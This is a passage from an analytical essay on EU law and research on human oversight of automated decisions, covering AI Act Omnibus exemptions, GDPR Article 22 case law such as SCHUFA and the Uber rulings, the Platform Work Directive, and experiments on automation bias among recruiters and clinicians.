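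Article 111(2) exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers, so until the design changes, Corwen seems to have no duty under Article 26 to train or support its recruiter, or even to follow Brindle's instructions. A manager who switches off the lock that holds back rejections probably does not change the tool's design, so the exemption would continue. The Act's bans also apply to old systems, but they would not help here.

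EDRi points out that the exemption rewards providers who rush products to market before the deadline. The EDPB and EDPS, which had objected to such an exemption as early as 2021, warned that a later cut-off would let more systems benefit from it. The exemption may also discourage improvements. If Brindle redesigned the recruiter's screen to hide the ranking until the recruiter had formed an opinion, it might become subject to all the high-risk duties at once, so keeping the old screen would be cheaper.

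It is reasonable to spare manufacturers from rebuilding equipment that was lawful when they sold it, especially if it is expensive and long-lived. The argument is weaker for software that the provider updates every few weeks. "Unit" and "type and model" are also awkward terms for a service that runs on Brindle's own servers.

It is not even entirely clear what kind of change brings an old system under the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, while Article 111(2) refers to significant changes in design. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. But the test for a substantial modification refers back to the provider's original conformity assessment, and an old system may never have had one.

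Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed. A city council that bought Brindle's tool in November 2027 has until then, while Corwen could keep using the same version indefinitely. Corwen's applicants might still benefit if Brindle has to improve the tool for councils and finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same product. A council that buys a tool first marketed after 2 December 2027 cannot wait until 2030.

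### Safety components and machines

AI built into a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

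Software that detects a hand in a lift's closing door is a safety component, but software that predicts where people are waiting is not, because a bad prediction only makes them wait longer. A program that adjusts the motor's speed to save electricity is harder to classify. The manufacturer will call it optimisation, but it should still count as a safety component if a fault could make the lift move dangerously fast.

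The new definition therefore excludes little that needs oversight, if someone checks the manufacturer's account of what happens when the software fails. EDRi fears that manufacturers will describe risky systems as efficiency tools. If one does and no authority notices, nobody will enforce the Act's requirement that a person can override or stop the system.

The change is larger for machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of the Act's first annex, where sector law governs the products and most of the Act does not apply. So Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to an AI braking system in a forklift truck. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

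Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a near miss with such a truck. A warehouse worker steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the fault lay with the sensors, the training data or the AI itself. Ståhl and Romani, who lead the European Trade Union Confederation's work on this, want the Commission to act well before 2028 and to show how it will carry over each safeguard.

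The wait until August 2028 comes from the general postponement, since the AI Act's duties for machines would not have started any earlier under the new timetable. Moving those duties into machinery law matters more if the Commission is late, because the new duties will exist only once the Commission has written them, whereas the Act's would have started automatically.

The Commission must carry over requirements that include design for human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. The forklift driver should therefore get a truck with a working override and a record of what its software did. General workplace safety law will still require the employer to train drivers, but not to give anyone the authority and support to oversee the AI.

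industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, sees the change as part of a trend. In the 2023 revision of machinery law, the number of machine categories that need an outside assessment fell from 25 to six. Before the deal, industriAll Europe asked whether there was any evidence that the AI Act placed a disproportionate burden on machine makers. It was a fair question, since EDRi says that the Commission produced no robust impact assessment.

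EDRi also worries about machines that monitor workers or set their pace. Some of these will probably remain under the AI Act. The move affects AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine, but the Act separately lists software that evaluates employees as high-risk.

Medical devices and toys stay in the stricter part of the annex. *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomes this. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. Whether patients lose any protection will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

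### AI literacy and what the legislators kept

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such efforts. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked the legislators to keep the obligation on providers and deployers. The legislators kept it but weakened it, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

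Until December 2027, the literacy duty is the main training duty in the Act that applies to Corwen's recruiter, and it may remain so for an exempt older tool. Corwen could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if the recruiter still did not understand how the tool fails. According to Recital 8, strict obligations would not suit every company and would particularly burden smaller ones. That makes sense for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but much less for a supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants. Article 26 will eventually require proper training for new high-risk tools, so the weaker literacy duty matters most for old tools and for systems outside the high-risk category.

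The Omnibus also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias, which could help oversight. Corwen could use this to find out whether the tool marks down applicants from one ethnic group, which no single file would reveal, but the provision does not oblige it to check. The legislators improved on the Commission's proposal, which had a looser test, by allowing such processing only where it is strictly necessary, as the EDPB and EDPS had recommended. EDRi still fears that using sensitive data will become routine.

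The fundamental rights impact assessment also remains, although deployers may now refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them. EDRi worries that some will use this as a reason to skip the rest of the fundamental rights assessment. A council's data protection assessment may, for example, cover who can open an applicant's file but not whether the recruiter has time to read it.

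The Commission's clearest defeat was over its proposal to abolish a registration duty. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. The high-risk oversight duties then do not apply, but the provider must still register the system in a public EU database. The Commission estimated that abolishing this duty would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year. The EDPB and EDPS called the savings negligible and warned that providers would claim the exemption too readily if nobody could see them doing so.

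The legislators kept the obligation, but the public entry no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The entry still states the condition the provider relies on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment. An applicant or a journalist can therefore learn that a provider has declared its hiring software harmless, but will have to persuade an authority to ask for the reasons.

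## When a person's involvement counts in law

The AI Act will not require Corwen to train or support its recruiter until December 2027, and may never require it for an older tool. But an applicant whom the tool rejects can already complain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Whether the complaint succeeds depends largely on how much real influence the recruiter has over the decision.

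Those who favour trained overseers treat that approval as a safeguard, while others see it as a formality that mainly protects the company. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without specifying what the person does. They also point out that companies have a legal incentive to involve a person, since some GDPR rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. They are right about the GDPR's wording, but regulators and courts have made it harder for companies to avoid those rights by involving a person in name only.

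### Decisions that nobody really takes

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A recital gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so a job rejection is serious enough to count. Nobody has to invoke the right for it to apply. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

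Much therefore depends on the word "solely". Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the European data protection authorities' guidelines count a decision as solely automated unless a person is meaningfully involved. That person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Involvement does not count if it is only a symbolic gesture, or if the person routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it.

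Corwen's recruiter, with 28.8 seconds per application, would probably fail this test for most files. A sensible-looking division of labour can also fail. If the recruiter spends the whole day reading the 50 highest-ranked applications and never opens the other 950, a person has chosen whom to interview. But the applicant in 940th place will complain about being rejected, and the tool alone made that decision.

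Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. According to the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Corwen could try this argument, but it would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and hiring more recruiters is an obvious alternative. If it succeeded, it would still have to let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result, but a person would review only the cases of applicants who asked.

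### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions. If that argument had been enough, companies could easily have avoided Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and an employee at another sign the refusal.

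The CJEU rejected the argument and held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

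Brindle's ranking could be a decision in the same sense if Corwen's recruiters nearly always follow it. The cases differ in that SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, whereas Brindle may only process applicants' data on Corwen's behalf. If so, Corwen would be answerable under the GDPR, and there would be less of a gap in applicants' legal protection. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not obviously depend on which company runs the software.

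The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between recruiter and tool does not prove that the recruiter relied strongly on the tool. If the tool gives a low rank to applicants for lorry-driving jobs who have no licence, a careful recruiter will agree with it every time. It matters whether the recruiter reached that conclusion from the CV or from the ranking. A regulator could not tell this from Corwen's logs alone and would also have to examine how the review worked.

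### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, in one of three linked rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, four drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, these employees also had to look at other facts. On paper, this resembles the two-person check that the AI Act requires for face recognition.

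A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021. The drivers had not contested it, and EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. But the appeal judges found that the review for three of the drivers was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted these drivers. The employees worked remotely from Kraków, and TaxiPoint reports that Uber had not made their qualifications clear either.

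The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because an interview shows that somebody spoke to the driver, but not that this person was able or willing to overrule the software. A company could start holding short interviews that have no effect on its decisions.

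Still, the court was right to put the burden of proof on the company. A driver in London cannot know what happens in an office in Kraków, so a rule that made drivers prove the review was a formality would protect hardly anyone. Under this approach, Corwen would need more than a job description. It would need evidence of what its recruiter examined and what difference the review made.

In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the earlier ruling against it, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case concerned temporary deactivations for suspected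 fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions, so companies can learn little from the fine about how much review is enough. Uber disputes the finding, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Uber will challenge the fine, DutchNews.nl (2026) reports. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers had waited eight years for a regulator to act.

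### What a rejected person may ask to know

People can hardly contest a decision if they don't know how a company reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the resulting judgment, such a customer can demand that the company describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

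Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since few customers could understand it. It may be more useful to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. A rejected applicant could then learn that the tool would have shortlisted them without the two-year gap in their CV, and could reply that they were having cancer treatment during that time. A company that wants to protect trade secrets cannot simply refuse. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

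In the Amsterdam cases, the court held that people have a right to such information only about solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a wider view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not solely automated. On the Amsterdam reading, if Corwen improved its review enough to satisfy Article 22, its applicants would lose their right to an explanation.

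SCHUFA has since narrowed the gap, because people now have the right when a score largely determines the outcome, even if a person signs the letter. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows it further by letting people ask a deployer to explain the role that a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them, whether or not a person made the decision. But that right depends on the system's high-risk status, so applicants can hardly use it before the rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

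### A stricter rule for platform workers

The EU has gone further for people who find work through an app. The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies such as Uber and food delivery services. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans for the directive, cites the EU institutions' estimate that more than 28 million people work through such platforms.

Under Article 10, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. A platform cannot rely on the GDPR's three exceptions to avoid this rule. The rule applies even if a driver once consented to automated decisions, or if the suspension will last only a day.

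At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. They must employ enough people to supervise and evaluate the systems effectively. These people need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. The AI Act does not give Corwen's recruiter equivalent protection.

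Article 11 lets individual workers have a person explain a decision that an automated system took or *supported*, which avoids the problem that Metikoš describes. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing to pay, the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply.

The directive does not specify what makes a decision count as taken by a human being, so a platform could still try to comply by having an employee click "confirm" all day. This would be harder to sustain, however, because the employee would have to give reasons that fit the particular driver, and a template about "irregular activity" would soon look inadequate if 200 drivers compared their letters.

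National governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft law were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported in May that the German government was still drafting its law and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work.

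Delays in adopting national law matter because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A driver in a country without the new law cannot sue Uber for breaking the directive, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Until the new law is in force, the driver must rely mainly on Article 22.

### Deciding and supervising

Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, and the AI Act as requiring that a person be able to stop the system. Corwen's recruiter makes the decisions while Brindle's lock is on, but only supervises once it is off.

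One clear advantage of requiring a person to decide is that nothing takes effect until they do. If a recruiter who must approve every rejection falls ill, the rejections wait, whereas they would still go out if the recruiter were only supervising the system. That is a good reason to insist on a person's decision when a mistake would cause immediate harm, as it would for a driver whose rent depends on their account.

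Baum and Laux nevertheless argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than someone who merely approves everything. Some arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose the tool unfairly marks down a tenth of Corwen's 1,000 daily applicants. A supervisor who checks 50 random files in an eight-hour day has more than nine minutes for each. The chance that none of the 50 contains the error is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the supervisor will almost certainly come across it and has a fair chance of recognising it in that time. A recruiter who must approve all 1,000 files in the same day has only 28.8 seconds for each and may not recognise any of the hundred errors.

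Sampling is less likely to catch a rare error. If the tool misreads a single foreign diploma, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including that file. Sampling can reveal a pattern, but it is unlikely to help an applicant with an unusual problem, who needs someone to read their file or a quick way to complain.

Sampling would not satisfy Article 22 either, because the tool alone would still have decided the other 950 applications. Corwen could therefore have excellent supervision by the AI Act's standard and still break the GDPR. It needs both kinds of involvement, and the cheapest solution is to give both jobs to the same recruiter. Baum and Laux warn against this, because someone who has approved 900 rejections is badly placed to notice that the process is flawed. If a company can't avoid this arrangement, they suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern, and that the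 software flag where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

For job applications, Corwen would do best to give people enough time to read and decide the doubtful cases, and have a separate person test samples of the rest. It would still need a lawful basis for the clear rejections. The guidelines' example of sifting out irrelevant applications might provide one for rejecting applicants who lack a required licence. That example would be much harder to apply to applicants who the tool merely predicts would be mediocre at stacking shelves.

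### Tools that only prepare a decision

A provider may be able to avoid the AI Act's oversight duties altogether by arguing that a person makes the real decision. To qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), a system must not materially influence the outcome of decisions, and it must fit one of four descriptions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications. It may improve work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It may look for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher marking one class unusually harshly, provided it does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment.

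None of the conditions in Article 6(3) lets a provider escape high-risk classification merely by adding an "approve" button, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including predicting their performance at work. Tools that rank people, such as Brindle's tool and credit scores, fit this definition, so nominal human review does not exempt them.

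EU law is more lenient toward tools that don't evaluate people but determine what the decision-maker reads. For example, software might condense a three-hour asylum interview into one page, which a caseworker reads before deciding. The provider calls the software preparatory, and it doesn't score the applicant. But if the summary leaves out a sentence about threats from the police, the caseworker may exercise real judgement and still refuse the application in good faith, based on an incomplete account.

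A careful provider should not claim the exemption here, because the summary influences the substance of the decision. But the provider makes this assessment before sale, based on the system's intended purpose, and can assume that caseworkers will read the full transcript whenever something seems unclear. The immigration office is responsible for whether they have time to do so. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the Court considered how banks actually used the score and therefore refused to treat it as a mere preparatory step.

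The exemption can therefore reward nominal review in these cases, while removing a protection that would have improved it. The immigration office, for instance, does not have to train anyone to notice what the summary omits. Authorities can reclassify a system that a provider has wrongly declared harmless, but they would first have to suspect the error, and the public register no longer includes the provider's reasons.

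The exemption would work better if providers of summarising tools could claim it only after testing how often people open the original document and how much the summary changes their decisions. If testers hardly ever opened the original, the provider could not honestly call the summary preparatory.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as well. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make such decisions. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would weaken the most obvious reply to Corwen, which is that it could hire more recruiters. Applicants could still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

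The proposal has some merit, because a company that may lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pay someone to pretend to make it, and could have that person handle complaints properly instead. But many rejected applicants never complain, often because they don't know that anything went wrong. For them, the change would remove the only step where a person was supposed to look at their file.

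The Commission put this change in a separate proposal on data law, so the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026, did not amend Article 22. The Parliament and the Council would both have to approve the new wording before Corwen could rely on it.

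## Whether human overseers catch a system's errors

Data protection law and the AI Act both assume that a reviewer with enough time, information and authority will notice when a system is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this assumption is mostly false. If Green is right, Corwen could hire eleven recruiters instead of one, give them five minutes per application, and still unfairly reject many of the same people.

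### The case against relying on overseers

Green reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Some, like the GDPR, restrict only fully automated decisions. The most demanding ones call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer understands the algorithm, can override it and considers all the relevant information.

The research Green cites is discouraging on each of these points. American judges often override the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but frequently to detain people who would have been released under the algorithm. They are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In one encouraging case Green mentions, however,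 staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

Overseers miss errors partly because the task itself is difficult. An organisation usually buys a prediction tool because it expects the tool to predict better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to spot the bad predictions. Corwen's recruiter would have to tell which rankings are wrong without knowing how any of the applicants would have done in the job.

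Green's other objection is that a human check makes a poor system look acceptable and then provides someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, but the people who had chosen the system did not take responsibility for that decision.

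Wilson and colleagues call such reassurance "humanwashing" and want anyone who advertises a human in the loop to show what effect that person has. This demand is fair because it would expose a weakness that can't be seen in job descriptions and training certificates. The AI Act's oversight duties do not fall on Corwen's recruiter, but Corwen can still discipline the recruiter for missing an error, and a rejected applicant may be told only that an employee made a mistake.

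### A hiring experiment in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has tested human oversight on decisions much like Corwen's. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in the two countries perform two tasks. To represent job performance, participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To represent repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much to give back.

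The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it gave higher scores to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between these applicants in 12 pairs. Of them, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair version and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told everyone with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

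Professionals who used the generic version of the system followed it as readily as others followed the fair version. Those who worked without the system favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version led to discrimination against women and against Italian applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues do not call this automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, though this advantage may be overstated because the researchers had no separate data on which to check the models. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight works, since these professionals rejected the advice too often to gain from its accuracy but still followed it often enough to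 pass on its bias.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment suggests that the AI Act's rules on data and accuracy matter more for preventing it. Removing gender from the model reduced gender bias more than warning the reviewers did, but it did not reduce bias by nationality.

The experiment is a weaker test of recruiters' other task, noticing what the software cannot. The researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same few facts about each applicant. These did not include a CV, so the professionals could not discover, for example, that a gap in employment was due to cancer treatment. In later interviews, participants said they added most by judging a person's particular situation, which they could not do in the experiment.

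### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments have an advantage over hiring experiments because someone can usually establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They believed a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each image was. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

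When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, the AI was simulated, and a product wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long. The figures therefore show how far wrong advice can mislead a specialist, but not how often it does so in a hospital.

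Fluent text may be even more persuasive than a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, all had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot errors, and could modify or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Half received correct suggestions for six cases. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

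Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the correct suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial did not compare either result with accuracy without suggestions, so it does not show whether a hospital should switch the software off. It also does not show how much the training helped, since everyone had it. But it does show that doctors with far more training than Corwen is likely to give a recruiter still miss errors.

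*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The researchers counted an error as automation bias if the clinician had read the scan correctly without AI but followed the AI to a wrong answer.

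This happened 132 times in 8,000 readings, while the AI corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so total errors fell from roughly 1,020 to 290. The 45.5% is a share of those 290 errors. Clinicians from outside sports medicine improved the most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, but were also the most easily misled. The study was a laboratory test on a single question, without patients, and two of the researchers worked for an AI company.

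By contrast, a 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. They lost accuracy mainly on decisions and where the AI was already better than the people. The studies tested older systems, and people who do worse with AI than the better of the two can still do better than people without help. In the knee study, the combination was more accurate than either the people alone or the AI alone, which was right about 91% of the time.

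*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews the medical research and reports that AI sometimes improves clinicians' decisions and sometimes doesn't, often for unclear reasons. Simple arithmetic explains some of the difference between good and bad combinations of human and AI.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

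Suppose Brindle's tool produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 12 errors and leaves 8, but also adds 49 new errors by overturning 5% of the 980 correct outputs, so the total rises from 20 errors to 57.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > wrongful-overturn rate × share of outputs that are correct

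In this example, the reviewer corrects errors in 1.2% of all outputs (0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012) but introduces errors in 4.9% (0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049). To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the correct outputs.

| Situation, per 1,000 outputs | Wrong before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
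| The original example | 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| The reviewer catches every error | 20 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| The reviewer wrongly overturns only 1% | 20 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| The tool is wrong 100 times | 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| The clinicians in the knee study | 91 | 30 | 6 | 36 |

Even if the original reviewer caught every error, their needless corrections would still leave more errors than the tool made by itself. Review becomes worthwhile when the reviewer overturns fewer correct outputs, because these are so much more numerous than errors that a small rate of needless corrections outweighs a high catch rate. The knee clinicians caught about two thirds of the AI's errors, hardly more than the original reviewer, but they overturned fewer than 1% of the AI's correct answers.

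A less accurate tool would also make the same reviewer useful. At these catch and overturn rates, review fixes as many errors as it introduces when about 7.7% of the outputs are wrong. So as a tool improves, its overseers have to become more careful to avoid doing more harm than good, and they get less practice at finding errors. Bauer similarly argues that overseers lose the ability to step in precisely when the system is good.

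The example treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose the 20 wrong outputs are good applicants whom the tool rejects, and the 49 new errors are weak applicants whom the recruiter invites to an interview. Corwen then holds 49 unnecessary interviews to give 12 people a fair chance. The review is worth it if an unfair rejection is more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary interview, and most applicants would probably say it is much worse than that. If the 49 new errors were also unfair rejections, this reasoning would not justify the review.

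Corwen could also have a second person check every output that the first reviewer wants to change, which is only 61 files out of 1,000. If the second person confirms 11 of the 12 good corrections and stops 44 of the 49 bad ones, 14 errors remain, fewer than the tool made alone. Some agencies already require a supervisor to approve overrides, and Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. However, reviewers may stop proposing changes because each one means extra paperwork. If the first reviewer doesn't propose half of the 12 good corrections, much of the benefit disappears.

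### What helps an overseer

Defenders of oversight reply that many of these experiments tested people under poor conditions. An overseer who has time, independent information, authority and feedback, and who is regularly tested with planted errors, might do much better. The evidence that these conditions help is uneven.

Independent information is the best-supported remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on over-reliance to language models that use software tools, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Even Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, considers this one promising. Corwen could hide the ranking until its recruiter has recorded a first impression, but this would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save, so Corwen might do it only for a sample of files or borderline cases.

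Another approach is to hide the AI's answer where it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that withholding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the cases in which the AI misled a clinician, while losing only 3.2% of its useful corrections. Total errors would have fallen by only 8.6%. The researchers calculated these figures from existing answers and did not run a new test. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, studied the same idea as a remedy for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. Similarly, if Brindle knew that the tool often misreads foreign diplomas, it could hide the ranking for applicants who have them, and the recruiter would have to read those files properly.

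Explanations help overseers only in some cases. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task without it, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. If an applicant is ranked low for having no forklift licence, the recruiter can check that in seconds. But if the explanation is that the applicant's wording suggests poor teamwork, the recruiter has nothing to check, and the explanation may only make the ranking seem more considered.

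The knee study offers a little evidence on time. Clinicians from outside sports medicine spent 16.1 seconds on a scan working alone and 8.9 seconds with the AI, while the experts spent between eight and nine seconds either way. The AI also misled this first group more easily, which fits the idea that they checked less, although they also knew less to begin with. A few seconds can evidently be enough for a specialist with one question about one image, but this doesn't show that 28.8 seconds is enough to judge somebody's career.

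Overseers need the authority to override a system, but that authority does not achieve much by itself. The American judges had it, and so did the professionals in Italy and Germany, who could choose any applicant they liked. In interviews, those professionals said that if their view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they would put the company first. Corwen's recruiter may therefore be free to override the tool and still not do so, because they think they know what the company wants.

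The same professionals complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right, and they asked for guidance on when to override. Such feedback is hard to give in hiring. Corwen sees only how the people it hires perform, so a recruiter who wrongly rejects 12 good applicants a week will never find out.

Planting errors is one way to fill that gap. The mammography experiment and the trial with language-model advice both used planted errors to measure the participants, and they do not show whether regular tests would keep people alert. Timing may matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, and the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions. A firm that wants sceptical overseers could instead include several bad rankings in a recruiter's first week and then reveal which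 ones they were. It would have to reveal correct rankings too, or its staff might simply learn to distrust the tool, which the arithmetic above shows would have serious drawbacks.

### What awareness can achieve

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14(4)(b) of the Act, which concerns awareness of automation bias, appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to put a notice in the manual.

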